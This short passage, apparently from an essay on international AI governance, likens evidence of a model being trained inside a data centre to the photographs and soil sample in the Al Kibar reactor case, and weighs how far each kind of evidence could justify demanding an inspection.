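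Evidence from inside a data centre about the model in training, such as files, logs or a witness, would be the equivalent of the photographs from Al Kibar. Cooling towers and missing chips would be closer to the soil sample. They could justify demanding an explanation or an inspection, but a refusal would not prove much either, since few governments would let a rival's inspectors into an ordinary military computing centre.
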